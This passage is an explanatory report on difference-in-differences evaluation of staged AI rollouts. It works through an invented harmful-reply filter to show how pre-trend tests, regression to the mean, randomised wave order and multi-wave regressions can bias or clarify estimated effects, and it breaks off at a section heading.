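# Pre-trend tests in evaluations of staged AI deployments, and the bias that pre-testing adds

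## What a staged rollout lets an evaluator compare

A staged rollout releases a system to different groups of users, sites or countries on different dates. The group that receives it on a given date is called a wave. Companies release new AI models this way, as well as safety measures such as content filters. Until a later wave receives the system, an evaluator can compare its users with those who already have it.

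The usual method is difference-in-differences. Evaluators take the change in the average outcome of the group that received the deployment (the treated group) and subtract the change in the comparison group's average over the same period. The result measures the deployment's effect only if both averages would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators run a pre-trend test, a statistical test of whether the two groups' trends differed before launch. If they find no difference, they report the effect.

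Economists made pre-trend tests routine. In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) found 70 papers, published in three leading journals between 2014 and mid-2018, with a chart that let readers check by eye for differences in earlier trends. Roth warned that the test often has little chance of detecting such a difference, and that reporting an estimate only when a study passes the test can make the estimate's error worse.

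### Why releases come in waves

Companies mostly give caution as their reason for staging releases. In June 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relayed a report that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In September, Google limited the release of Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withheld it from the public for the time being (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

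Staged access also appears in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "staging the access to the model" among the safety mitigations that suit the code. In the code's own example, as reported by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a provider starts with registered API users and widens access after successful monitoring. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign the code also accept that they should keep assessing whether their mitigations work. Someone therefore has to estimate the effect of mitigations introduced in stages.

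Other reasons are practical. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) recommends small pilots because they reveal logistical problems and limit the harm if a system fails, but adds that pilot data are rarely good enough to establish effectiveness. Sellers of business software have commercial motives. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes vendors who give AI features first to the customers with the most engaged administrators, the most seats or the best relationship with the vendor. The order isn't random in any of these cases, so the waves may differ in ways that affect the outcome.

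### Two comparisons that mislead

The simplest evaluation compares outcomes before and after launch. Wilder and Zhou show how this can mislead, using the example of an organisation whose results were already improving when it deployed an AI system. The system did net harm, because results after launch were worse than they would have been had the earlier trend continued. It still appears to have helped in a before-and-after comparison, because average results were better after launch than before.

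Launches usually coincide with other events that could affect the outcome. In August 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a stricter mode of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, wrote that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. At the time, OpenAI faced a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). If harmful conversations with teenagers had fallen that September, the cause might have been the new mode, the start of the school year, publicity about the lawsuits, or some other change that OpenAI made in response to them.

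Comparing users with non-users on a single date avoids confusing the feature's effect with changes over time, but the two groups may differ for other reasons. Users in the teenage mode are younger than those outside it and would differ from them in any month. When people can choose whether to switch on a new feature, the freeCodeCamp author notes, heavy users do so early and lighter users may wait for months. The gap between users and non-users then combines the feature's effect with every lasting difference between the groups.

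Difference-in-differences deals with part of each problem. It compares the changes in the two groups, which removes any lasting difference between them and anything that moves both equally. The freeCodeCamp simulation has 50,000 users of a product with an AI feature that raises task completion by 5 percentage points. Wave 1 received the feature in week 20. Completion rose from 59.2% to 64.3% in wave 1 and fell from 55.6% to 55.5% in wave 2, which was still waiting. Comparing the waves only after launch would put the effect at 8.8 points, while difference-in-differences gives 5.3, close to the true 5.

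### A filter that does nothing

The simulation worked because only the feature made the two waves diverge. From here on, this report uses an invented example in which something else also makes them diverge.

A company builds a filter for harmful replies from its chatbot and gives it to wave 1 three months before wave 2. The outcome is the number of harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. Month 0 is the last month before wave 1's launch, and month 1 is the first month with the filter. The expected rates, meaning the averages over many repetitions of the same rollout, are these:

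| Month | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Gap (wave 1 minus wave 2) | Gap relative to month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 21.96 | 22.00 | −0.04 | +1.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 | 22.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 18.04 | 22.00 | −3.96 | −1.96 |

The filter has no effect whatever. Wave 1's rate was falling by 1.96 a month for some other reason, and it went on falling. An evaluator who compares the waves in month 1 will expect to find 3.96 fewer harmful replies with the filter than without. The before-and-after comparison in wave 1 gives an expected fall of 1.96. The expected difference-in-differences is

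(18.04 − 20.00) − (22.00 − 22.00) = −1.96,

the same as the before-and-after figure, since wave 2 stood still. All three credit a useless filter with a success.

To see where the error gets in, it helps to write down what the evaluator is after. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set the method out in terms of potential outcomes. Every user has two of them in month 1: Y₁(filter), the rate of harmful replies with the filter, and Y₁(no filter), the rate without it. The evaluator sees only one. The target is the effect on the treated, the average effect of the deployment on those who received it:

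effect on the treated = E[Y₁(filter) − Y₁(no filter) | wave 1],

where E[… | wave 1] stands for the expected average in wave 1. The first term is observable. The second is the rate that wave 1 would have had in month 1 without the filter, and the evaluator has to fill it in from elsewhere. Two assumptions make that possible.

Parallel trends is the assumption that, without the deployment, both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount:

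E[Y₁(no filter) − Y₀(no filter) | wave 1] = E[Y₁(no filter) − Y₀(no filter) | wave 2].

No anticipation is the assumption that the deployment has no effect before it starts. Under this assumption, wave 1's rate in month 0 is the same as it would have been if no filter were planned. If the company announced the filter in advance and some users immediately stopped asking for harmful material, the month 0 rate would already include part of the effect, and the evaluator would subtract that part from the result.

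Under both assumptions, the missing rate is wave 1's rate in month 0 plus wave 2's change from month 0 to month 1. In the example, that is 20.00 + 0 = 20.00. The true figure is 18.04, the same rate wave 1 had with the filter, because the filter changed nothing. The evaluator's calculated rate is therefore 1.96 too high, and the entire error appears in the estimated effect as a benefit of the filter.

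Parallel trends allows the groups to differ in level. Wave 1 starts month 1 with a rate two points below wave 2's, and that difference alone would not violate the assumption. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) stress in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that the assumption does depend on the scale of measurement. When groups start from different levels, trends that are parallel in logarithms diverge in the original units. If some outside change cut harmful replies by a tenth everywhere, wave 2's rate would fall by 2.2 points from 22, and wave 1's by only 2.0 points from 20. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues also assume no spillovers, so one user's filter must not change what happens in another user's conversations.

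### Sampling error

A rollout happens only once, and the rates it produces differ by chance from the expected rates. The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across repeated samples. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of samples if the estimates are centred on that effect.

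In the example, the difference-in-differences has a standard error of 1. If the four wave-month rates behind it are independent and have equal variance, each has a standard deviation of 0.5, since four variances of 0.25 add up to 1. At a rate of about 20 per 10,000, that corresponds to roughly 800,000 independent conversations per wave each month. A sample that matched the expected rates would give an estimate of −1.96, with an interval from −3.92 to 0, which only just includes the true effect of zero. The interval allows for sampling error but not for the drift in wave 1, so more conversations would narrow it around −1.96 rather than zero.

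Conversations from the same user or company resemble each other, and this month's resemble last month's. Standard errors that ignore this correlation tend to be too small, so evaluators usually compute clustered standard errors, which allow for any pattern of correlation within a user, company or country. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues recommend clustering at the level at which units independently receive the treatment. If a company switches the filter on for whole countries, the country is the cluster, even if each one supplies millions of conversations. The standard formulas also need many clusters in both groups, so two countries with the filter are too few.

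### The event-study plot

The last column of the table, drawn as a chart, is an event-study plot: the estimated gap between the groups in each period before and after launch, relative to a reference period. Month 0 is the reference here, so its value is zero by construction. The other points are coefficients from a regression that takes out each user's own average level and each month's common movement, but for two groups and one launch date they amount to subtraction:

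month −1 coefficient = gap in month −1 − gap in month 0, expected value +1.96
month 1 coefficient = gap in month 1 − gap in month 0, expected value −1.96

The month 1 coefficient is the difference-in-differences already calculated. The month −1 coefficient is the same calculation for two months in which nobody had the filter. Roth splits each coefficient into a causal effect and a bias from the difference in trends. If there is no anticipation, the causal effect before launch is zero, so the coefficient consists only of bias and sampling error. In the example, the bias is +1.96 before launch and −1.96 after it. The signs differ because wave 1 is falling steadily relative to wave 2, so its relative position is higher in month −1 than in month 0, and lower in month 1.

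Abadie and colleagues plot coefficients from real data on American divorce law. Between 1969 and 1985, many states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. In the years before a state's reform, the coefficients rarely differ from zero by more than 0.1 divorces per 1,000 people. They rise to about 0.3 in the first seven years after reform, then drop, and end near −0.4. A single difference-in-differences estimate over the whole period is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.16, and shows neither the rise nor the later fall.

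Readers of such plots generally look for a break at the launch date. Roth (2024) notes that a jump or kink there is more convincing because a steady drift between the groups cannot explain it. The expected plot for the invented filter has no break, since its three points, +1.96, 0 and −1.96, lie on a straight line. But with only one pre-launch coefficient and a standard error of 1 on each side, an evaluator often could not tell that line from a flat start followed by a drop.

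### The test and two questions about it

The pre-trend test replaces judgment by eye with a rule. If trends were parallel before launch and nobody anticipated the filter, the month −1 coefficient should differ from zero only because of sampling error. The evaluator divides the estimate by its standard error, and the test passes if the result lies between −1.96 and +1.96. With a standard error of 1, an estimate of +1.5 passes and an estimate of +2.5 fails. With several pre-launch periods, the most common formal criterion in the papers Roth surveyed is that no individual pre-launch coefficient is significant by this rule. The example uses a drift of 1.96 to put the expected coefficient exactly on the threshold, so the test passes in about half of all samples even though the trends are never parallel.

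Passing a pre-trend test does not establish that the parallel-trends assumption holds. The freeCodeCamp author concluded that it "holds" after testing the simulated waves for a difference in slope before launch and obtaining a p-value of 0.44 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the true one were zero). But a test can miss a real difference, as it does half the time with the invented filter. The test also covers only the months before launch, while the evaluator needs the assumption to hold in the months after. The developers of the did package, widely used software for difference-in-differences, warn in their guide that trends may be parallel in the earlier period and not in the later one, or the other way round. They still count the test as a piece of evidence on whether a design is credible.

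The month −1 and month 1 coefficients are correlated because both subtract the gap in month 0. If wave 1 happens to have an unusually low rate that month, both coefficients come out too high. If the errors in the monthly gaps are independent and each has variance v, each coefficient has variance 2v and the two have covariance v, so their correlation is 0.5. An evaluator who keeps only the samples whose month −1 coefficient is small enough to pass the test is therefore also selecting among the month 1 coefficients, and the average reported effect may differ from the average over all samples.

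Specialists weigh these two problems differently. Roth urges researchers to consider methods that avoid the test. Abadie and colleagues accept the statistical objections but conclude that testing is usually worthwhile, because it screens out some of the studies whose trends diverge.

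## How the order of a rollout can confound the result, and what to fix before launch

A company's reasons for choosing who gets a filter first may also predict how the rate of harmful replies would have changed without the filter. Some of the resulting errors show up in data from the months before launch, where a pre-trend test can detect them. Others begin on launch day, so pre-launch data can't reveal them.

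### Changes that begin before launch

The drift in the invented example is comparatively easy to find. Suppose wave 1 consists of business customers whose administrators volunteered for the filter. Administrators keen enough to volunteer also keep improving the instructions they give the chatbot, so its harmful replies were already falling by 1.96 a month before the filter launched and kept falling afterward. With enough conversations, a test on the months before launch would almost always detect this trend.

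Anticipation also shows up in the pre-launch data, but evaluators can mistake it for drift. Suppose the company announces the filter at the start of month 0, a month before launch. Wave 1's expected rate is 22 in month −1, 20 in month 0 and 17 in month 1, while wave 2's stays at 22. The difference-in-differences from month 0 to month 1 is −3. If the announcement caused wave 1's fall in month 0, the rate would have stayed at 22 without the filter, and the effect in month 1 is −5. If the fall was part of a drift of −2 a month, the rate would have reached 18 without the filter, and the effect is −1.

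*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) has the general formula:

effect on the treated = difference-in-differences + anticipation effect in month 0 − difference in trends after launch

On the first reading, the anticipation effect is −2 and the trends are parallel, which gives −3 − 2 − 0 = −5. On the second, there is no anticipation and the difference in trends is −2, which gives −3 + 0 + 2 = −1. Both readings fit the same pre-launch rates, so a test on those rates cannot distinguish them, and evaluators have to find out when customers learned of the filter.

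### Changes that begin at launch

Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Boys have their bar mitzvahs at 13, but the ceremony does not cause the divergence.

An AI launch can also coincide with a change unrelated to the filter. If wave 1 receives an upgraded model on the same day, the evaluator estimates the combined effect of the launch and the upgrade. Giving both waves the upgrade helps only if it would change their rates by the same amount. An upgrade that mainly improves answers in English, for example, would do more for a wave of English-speaking customers. Data from earlier months cannot reveal these problems because the upgrade did not exist then, but the release log can show whether an upgrade coincided with the launch.

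Spillover between waves also starts at launch. Suppose the filter prevents 3 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations in wave 1, but some of the users it blocks move to accounts in wave 2 and raise the rate there by 1. The difference-in-differences estimate is −4, although the net reduction across two equally large waves is 3 − 1 = 2. But if engineers use the replies the filter catches to retrain the model that both waves share, wave 2 also improves and the filter looks weaker than it is.

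A change in how the company counts harmful replies can also confound the result. Suppose it uses a classifier, a program that labels each reply as harmful or harmless. If wave 1 moves to a new version of the classifier in month 1, and that version flags a tenth fewer replies, wave 1's rate drops from 20 to 18 with no change in what the chatbot wrote. Logging rules can have the same effect. If the system discards the log of a conversation that the filter ends, wave 1's count omits any harmful replies from earlier in that conversation.

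Changing the classifier for both waves at once is safer, but if their levels differ, the result still depends on the scale used. If wave 1 has had a steady rate of 20 for a year and wave 2 a steady 40, a new classifier that flags a tenth fewer replies makes a useless filter appear to add 2 harmful replies in the original units but change nothing in logarithms. Data from the pre-launch year can't show which scale to use, because steady rates are parallel on both. They could help only if something had moved both rates before launch. Roth and colleagues report that parallel trends on every scale essentially require one part of the population to be as good as randomly assigned and the rest to have the same distribution of outcomes in both periods.

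### When a spike in incidents prompts the launch

A company may introduce a safety measure because incidents have just risen, and start with the customers who had the most. An unusually bad month is partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so these customers usually have fewer incidents the next month even without the measure. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Two versions of the filter example show how it can make the pre-trend test unreliable.

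In the first version, the filter has no effect, and each customer's monthly rate is either 16 or 24 with equal probability, independent of other months. The company adds up each customer's rates for months −1 and 0 and gives the filter to the half with the highest totals, breaking ties at random.

In the second version, every customer has a rate of 20 in month −1. Each month after that, the rate moves up or down by 2 from its previous level, with equal chance. The company gives the filter to the customers whose rates rose in month 0. This time the filter lowers the rate by 3.

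| Expected rate | Month −1 | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month −1 coefficient | Difference-in-differences | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad months pass: wave 1 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Bad months pass: wave 2 | 18 | 18 | 20 | | | |
| Changes last: wave 1 | 20 | 22 | 19 | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| Changes last: wave 2 | 20 | 18 | 18 | | | |

When bad months are temporary, the waves move in parallel before launch but the estimate is wrong by 4, so parallel pre-trends are not sufficient for parallel trends after launch. When changes last, the waves diverge before launch but the estimate is exactly right, so parallel pre-trends are not necessary either. With a standard error of 1, the useless filter would pass the pre-trend test in 95% of samples, and the useful filter would fail it in about 98%.

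The useless filter passes the pre-trend test because the company's rule gives months −1 and 0 equal weight, so wave 1 is equally unlucky in both. An evaluator with data from month −2, which the company ignored, would see both waves at 20 and then a gap of 4 in month −1. The spike would also be visible if the company had looked only at month 0, because wave 1 would go from 20 to 24 and back to 20. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, on average, GDP similarly dipped shortly before countries became democracies, and they took this as clear evidence against parallel trends.

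Marx, Tamer and Tang (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods*, prove that the problem still occurs when outcomes partly carry over from one period to the next and units have lasting differences. If adoption depends on the sum of the two latest outcomes, and the spread of outcomes is the same in both periods, the pre-trends are equal but the later trends differ. In their model, whenever pre-trends are equal and adoption responds to the latest outcome, the estimate is biased in the opposite direction to that response. A company that deploys a filter in response to high rates of harmful replies will therefore overstate how much the filter reduces them.

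*Back to Feedback* (Bonhomme, 2025) explains why the test misses this. A pre-trend test can detect only whether adoption is related to the change in outcomes before launch. If adoption responds to past outcomes but not to later shocks, the bias depends on how adoption relates to the level of outcomes in the last month before launch. When bad months are temporary, wave 1 customers are more likely than others to have had a high rate, but no more likely to have had a rising one.

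This still matters when a company chooses whole countries, even though no single user's conversations would sway the decision. A scandal that increases harmful replies throughout a country can bring the filter there early, and the country's average will then regress to the mean just as a customer's does. Bonhomme makes the equivalent point about state policies. A state government may ignore one worker's bad year and still respond to a fall in employment across the state.

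### What the theory of selection requires

The two versions differ in how long a change lasts. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) generalized this observation in *Selection and parallel trends*. When units decide whether to adopt using a given set of information, parallel trends holds for every possible decision rule if and only if that information does not predict how a unit's outcome would change without the treatment.

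What that demands depends on what the decision-makers knew:

- If they chose on fixed traits, such as a customer's industry, those traits must not predict any change in the outcome beyond the change common to everyone.
- If they also used results up to month 0, the best forecast of how far a customer will be from the average in month 1 must be its distance from the average in month 0. Bad luck must last.
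- If evaluators assume nothing about the rule, every customer's outcome without the filter must change by exactly the same amount. Hardly any real outcome behaves like that.

For decisions that use earlier results, Ghanem and colleagues also derive the size of the error. Let ρ be the share of a customer's distance from the average that lasts into the next period. Then

bias = (ρ − 1) × (wave 1's average − wave 2's average before launch) + selection on later shocks

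The last term is zero if nobody who chose the order could foresee what would happen after launch. In the version where bad months are temporary, ρ is 0 and the gap before launch is 4, so the bias is −4. In the version where changes last, ρ is 1 and there is no bias. If half of each deviation lasted, ρ would be 0.5 and the bias would be −2. Parallel trends permits any gap in levels, but a large gap should still worry an evaluator because any departure of ρ from 1 is multiplied by the gap.

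They test this on an American job-training programme, where an experiment provides a benchmark. The data combine 185 trained workers with 15,992 people who were not in the experiment. Between 1974 and 1975, before the training, the two groups' earnings trends differed by $198 (standard error $280), so the data passed the pre-trend test. Difference-in-differences estimated that training raised earnings by $3,621 a year, compared with $1,794 in the experiment.

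The trained workers had earned $12,119 less than the comparison group in 1975. In the comparison group, about 70% of the difference between a person's earnings and the average remained in 1978, when the researchers measured the result. From this, the formula predicts a bias of about $3,700 if there was no selection on later shocks, and about $1,650 if that selection was the same as before training. The actual error was $1,827. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics halved the earlier gap between the groups and cut the error to $642. The case shows that the error can be large even when the test is passed, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, because these groups were unusually far apart.

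Shahn (2022) reached similar conclusions in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* by simulating 10 million subjects under each of several models. In one model, changes in the untreated outcome persist, as in the second filter example. In another, each subject has a fixed level plus temporary noise. A third combines lasting changes with temporary noise. When past outcomes influenced who received treatment, trends diverged for every combination of model and comparison group except one, in which changes persisted without noise and the comparison group was everyone not yet treated.

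The choice of comparison group matters because a subject's later treatment also depends on its outcomes. Suppose some customers receive the filter in month 4 because their rates rose in month 3. An evaluator who uses them as the comparison group has picked customers with rising rates, and wave 1 will look good by comparison. Customers who never get the filter are also a biased choice, because their rates never rose enough to prompt it. Shahn doubts that most outcomes resemble the one safe model, and suggests that difference-in-differences is generally better suited to unintended effects. For the filter, that might mean measuring how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions, as long as refusals played no part in choosing the rollout order.

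In *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies*, Renson, Dukes and Shahn (2025) offer a way to reason about parallel trends without a model of the outcome. The evaluator draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to what it affects. The method assumes that causally connected variables are correlated, which fails only if separate influences cancel exactly. The paper names three features of a diagram that count against parallel trends.

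Renson and colleagues reject parallel trends in two situations. In the first, past outcomes affect adoption, and other unmeasured causes also link adoption to later outcomes. In the second, a cause of adoption affects outcomes only before launch, or only after it. For example, an election in month 0 might increase abusive political messages in some countries and persuade the company to launch there early, but have no effect on outcomes in month 1. Renson and colleagues strongly doubt parallel trends, but don't reject them, when past outcomes affect later ones. This would happen if users who obtained a harmful reply shared the prompt that produced it.

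Drawing the diagram requires knowing how the rollout order was decided, and specialists can disagree about that. In 2014, for example, some American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Renson and colleagues expect that politics almost entirely determined which states did so, and that states' uninsured rates had little influence. Ghanem and colleagues, who study the expansion's effect on deaths, cite a survey in which governors named health outcomes as one of their considerations. A company evaluating its own filter can often ask whoever set the order.

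### When a pre-trend test can inform

*When should pre-trends be parallel?* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2026) applies the same theory to the test itself. It studies the most favourable case, where the same process drives outcomes before and after launch. If units opted in based on fixed traits, the usual assumptions make trends parallel in both periods, and the test can be informative. If they opted in based on earlier results, trends are parallel in both periods under every possible selection rule only if no unit had temporary shocks of its own before launch. That is rarely realistic, so an evaluator who insists on a pass may throw away a sound comparison, as with the useful filter above.

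A third possibility is that units opt in because of what they expect to happen. A customer about to release a product for teenagers may ask for the filter because it expects more trouble next month. Its earlier rates may look normal, so the test can pass even though the trends are about to diverge. Controlling for covariates can fail in a similar way if evaluators use only pre-launch values. If the number of young users each customer has keeps changing after launch and affects the outcome, controlling for the pre-launch number removes only part of the difference.

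Even an improved test cannot establish what wave 1's rate would have been in month 1 without the filter, because wave 1 had the filter that month. Suppose the rate with the filter was 17. If it would have been 20 without the filter, the filter prevented 3 harmful replies. If it would have been 17, the filter did nothing, and if 14, the filter added 3. All three possibilities are compatible with every rate observed in either wave, in any month, and data from more conversations or earlier months would not rule any of them out.

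A pre-trend test is therefore evidence only when combined with an assumption that connects the period before launch to the period after. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) defends preliminary tests by assuming that if the violations before launch are below a level chosen in advance, the violations afterwards are no worse than those before. Under that assumption, passing the test is informative. The useless filter breaks the assumption, since its violation was 0 before launch and −4 after. Whether the assumption is reasonable in a real rollout depends on how the company chose its waves.

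### Drawing lots for the order

The company can remove most of these doubts by choosing the waves at random. Customers with keen administrators, recent spikes or risky plans are then equally likely to be in either wave. The expected change without the filter is the same in both waves, so parallel trends holds because of the random assignment, and the company doesn't have to infer it from earlier data. It holds in logarithms as well as in the original units. If the company had chosen the waves at random in the version where bad months pass, both waves would have had an expected rate of 20 in all three months, and the expected estimate would have been 0.

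Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show that a random order also allows more precise estimates. They consider estimates of the form

gap after launch − β × gap before launch

Evaluators can estimate a deployment's effect by taking the gap in outcomes after launch between groups that have the system and groups still waiting for it, then subtracting β times the gap between the same groups before launch. With β = 1 this is difference-in-differences, and with β = 0 it is a plain comparison after launch. If the rollout order is random, the gap before launch is zero on average, so any fixed β gives the right answer on average. The most precise choice depends on how well earlier outcomes predict later ones. If random variation in outcomes is independent from month to month, subtracting the earlier gap only adds noise, and β should be 0. If changes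 in outcomes persist, β should be close to 1. Evaluators can estimate the best value from the data.

The gain can be large. Roth and Sant'Anna reanalysed a training programme for Chicago police officers, which the city introduced in random order. The original study had reported large falls in complaints, but its analysis contained a statistical error. The corrected estimates showed no significant effect on complaints but could not rule out a reduction of up to 33% of the earlier average. The more efficient estimator ruled out reductions above 13%.

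A random order also allows a permutation test. The evaluator recalculates the estimate for every order the lottery could have produced and counts how many of these estimates are at least as large as the actual one. If the filter affected nobody, this test has the correct false-positive rate even in small samples.

Small samples remain a problem. If a company draws three of six countries for wave 1, there are 20 possible draws. Swapping the two waves gives an estimate of the same size with the opposite sign, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The result therefore can't meet the usual 0.05 threshold, however well the filter works. With four of eight countries, there are 70 possible draws and the minimum is about 0.03. An unlucky draw can also leave the waves quite different. An evaluator who finds a pre-launch gap after a properly run lottery should attribute it to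 chance and adjust for it, though a very large gap is a reason to check whether staff followed the draw.

Randomisation doesn't prevent spillover. Assigning whole organisations or countries reduces it, because most contact between users happens within them, but leaves fewer units to randomise. Randomisation also doesn't rule out anticipation, which Roth and Sant'Anna have to assume is absent. Keeping the dates from customers until launch makes that assumption more plausible. Randomising the rollout also doesn't reduce the confounding from a model upgrade that reaches only wave 1 on launch day.

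Attrition, the loss of users during the study, can bias the comparison even when a lottery assigned users to waves. Suppose a tenth of wave 1's users have a rate of 110 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations and the rest have a rate of 10, for an average of 20 if all users are equally active. The filter annoys the first group, who leave, and changes nothing for the others. Wave 1's rate falls to 10, and the filter appears to have halved the harm per conversation. Evaluators should keep everyone in their assigned wave and report departures separately. Counting harmful replies per assigned user keeps the comparison fair, but it still counts a user as a success if they have taken the same requests to another company's chatbot.

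Some companies will refuse to randomise the whole rollout order, perhaps because certain customers face greater danger. They can still draw lots among customers of similar priority. If that is also impossible, Roth and Sant'Anna suggest that timing may be closer to random among units that are all eventually treated. They cite a study of American social security office closures, in which some characteristics predicted whether an office would close, but none consistently predicted when.

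### Other decisions to make before launch

Once the last wave has the filter, there are no customers without it left for comparison. The company can prevent this by keeping a held-out group of customers, chosen by lot before launch, who go without the filter for a fixed period after everyone else has it. Evaluators can then see whether the effect fades as users learn to get round the filter. Because the group is random, its members don't differ systematically from the rest, unlike customers who go without the filter because they never had a spike. Withholding a safety measure exposes people to harm, so the group should be small and the company should decide beforehand what result would end the comparison early. But a very small group makes the estimate imprecise, however many customers have the filter.

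Evaluators also need enough months of data from before launch. The data should at least start before the period the company consulted when it chose the rollout order, since a spike may otherwise look like a normal level. The number of months also limits what evaluators can assume about the shape of a trend. In *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), the first-order assumption is that the gap between groups would have stayed constant, the second-order assumption is that it would have followed a straight line, and higher orders allow more complicated curves. A wave treated in the second period of the data supports only the first-order assumption, while one treated in the tenth supports assumptions up to the ninth order. Checking an assumption takes at least one more pre-launch period than its order, so a straight line needs three. The filter example has only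 two, so its steady drift could not be checked against a curve.

The outcome measure should stay the same throughout. The safest arrangement is to store the conversations from both waves and every month, then score them all at the end with one version of the classifier, without information about which wave each came from. This requires logging conversations the same way whether or not the filter acts. If privacy rules prevent storage, the company can run the old and new classifiers side by side for a month and measure how their counts differ in each wave.

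Finally, evaluators should write down their planned analysis before they see any results. They should specify the comparison group, the last month before anticipation could have affected the outcome, the scale of the outcome, the level at which they will cluster standard errors, and what they will do if the pre-trend test fails. They should also record who set the order of the waves, what figures those people had seen, and which other changes the company had scheduled for the same dates, because the people who know may have left by the time anyone questions the result.

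## Running the pre-trend test when there are several waves

With one launch date and one earlier month, the pre-trend test was a single subtraction. A rollout in several waves is harder to test because wave 3 may still lack the filter long after wave 1 gets it. The evaluator has to choose the comparison customers, the estimator and the reference month, then estimate the pre-launch coefficients, compute standard errors that match how the company assigned the waves, and apply a pass rule. Any of these choices can change whether the same data pass the test.

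### Choosing the comparison group

An evaluator can compare each wave only with never-treated customers, such as a held-out group, or with everyone who is not yet treated. The manual for `att_gt`, the main function of the did package, defines the second group as the never-treated plus the later waves until they launch. This larger group gives more precise estimates, but parallel trends then has to hold for the later waves too. If the company randomly selected a reasonably large held-out group, the never-treated comparison is safer. If every customer will eventually get the filter, only the not-yet-treated comparison is available, and it ends when the last wave launches. Customers who know their launch date may change their behaviour early, so they should leave the comparison group when they find out.

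Waves that already have the filter should not serve as a comparison. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call such comparisons "forbidden". Suppose the filter's effect in wave 1 is still growing, so wave 1's rate of harmful replies keeps falling. Compared with wave 1, wave 2 will seem to be getting worse before its own launch, even if its rate is steady.

### How the usual regression produces a false pre-trend

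Few evaluators would make that comparison on purpose, but a standard regression makes it for them. The two-way fixed-effects regression describes each rate as a sum:

rate = wave's own level + month's common level + coefficient for the month relative to launch

Month 0 is again the last month before launch, based on each wave's own launch date. All waves share one coefficient for each month relative to launch. This is harmless if the filter works equally well in every wave, but early waves often benefit more or less than later ones.

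Suppose wave 1 gets the filter in calendar month 1, wave 2 gets it in month 2, and an equally large held-out group never gets it. The filter lowers the rate by 6 in wave 1 and by 1 in wave 2. Without the filter, every rate would have stayed at 20, so parallel trends holds exactly.

| Expected rate | Calendar month 0 | Calendar month 1 | Calendar month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
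| Wave 2 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Held-out group | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Calendar month 0 is relative month −1 for wave 2, and no other wave contributes to that coefficient. Comparing wave 2 directly with the held-out group gives (20 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 0, as it should, but the regression gives −2.

The error starts with the shared coefficient for the first month of the filter. Least squares sets it at −3.5, halfway between the true effects of −6 and −1. Wave 2's rate fell by only 1, so a fall of 3.5 fits badly, and the regression makes up part of the difference by setting wave 2's own level at 22. In calendar month 0, where the common level is zero by construction, wave 2's actual rate was 20. The month −1 coefficient is the only term left to cover the gap, so it comes out at −2. In general, with these three equal groups, the false pre-trend is

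0.4 × (wave 1's first-month effect − wave 2's first-month effect) = 0.4 × (−6 + 1) = −2.

More conversations would make this false alarm more certain, because they shrink the standard error and leave the −2 where it is.

The same error can hide a real pre-trend. If wave 2's rate had been 22 in calendar month 0, it would have fallen by 2 before the launch, and the correct coefficient would be +2. The regression's error of −2 would cancel this, giving an estimate of zero.

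Sun and Abraham (2018) showed that when waves launch at different times, effects from other periods can contaminate any coefficient in such a regression, and apparent pre-trends can arise solely because effects differ between waves. The did package guide has a simulation with 6,988 units in which parallel trends holds throughout. When the effects followed the same path in every wave, the regression's two pre-launch coefficients were 0.04 and 0.02. When earlier waves benefited more, the coefficients rose to 0.94 and 0.42, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05, so the test clearly rejected parallel trends even though it held. A test using separate estimates for each wave did not reject it (p = 0.79).

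Without a held-out group, a regression with a coefficient for every relative month but one cannot separate a steady trend shared by all waves from one tied to each wave's launch, as Borusyak and colleagues prove. Suppose wave 2 launches two months after wave 1, both rates fall by 1 every month, and wave 2's rate is always 2 higher. The filter may do nothing while rates fall everywhere. Equally, each wave's rate may depend only on how many months it is before or after its own launch, with customers improving in anticipation before launch and because of the filter afterward. Software may then drop a wave or month indicator arbitrarily, which can tilt the whole plot and suggest a pre-trend where there is none.

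### Estimators that keep treated months out of the test

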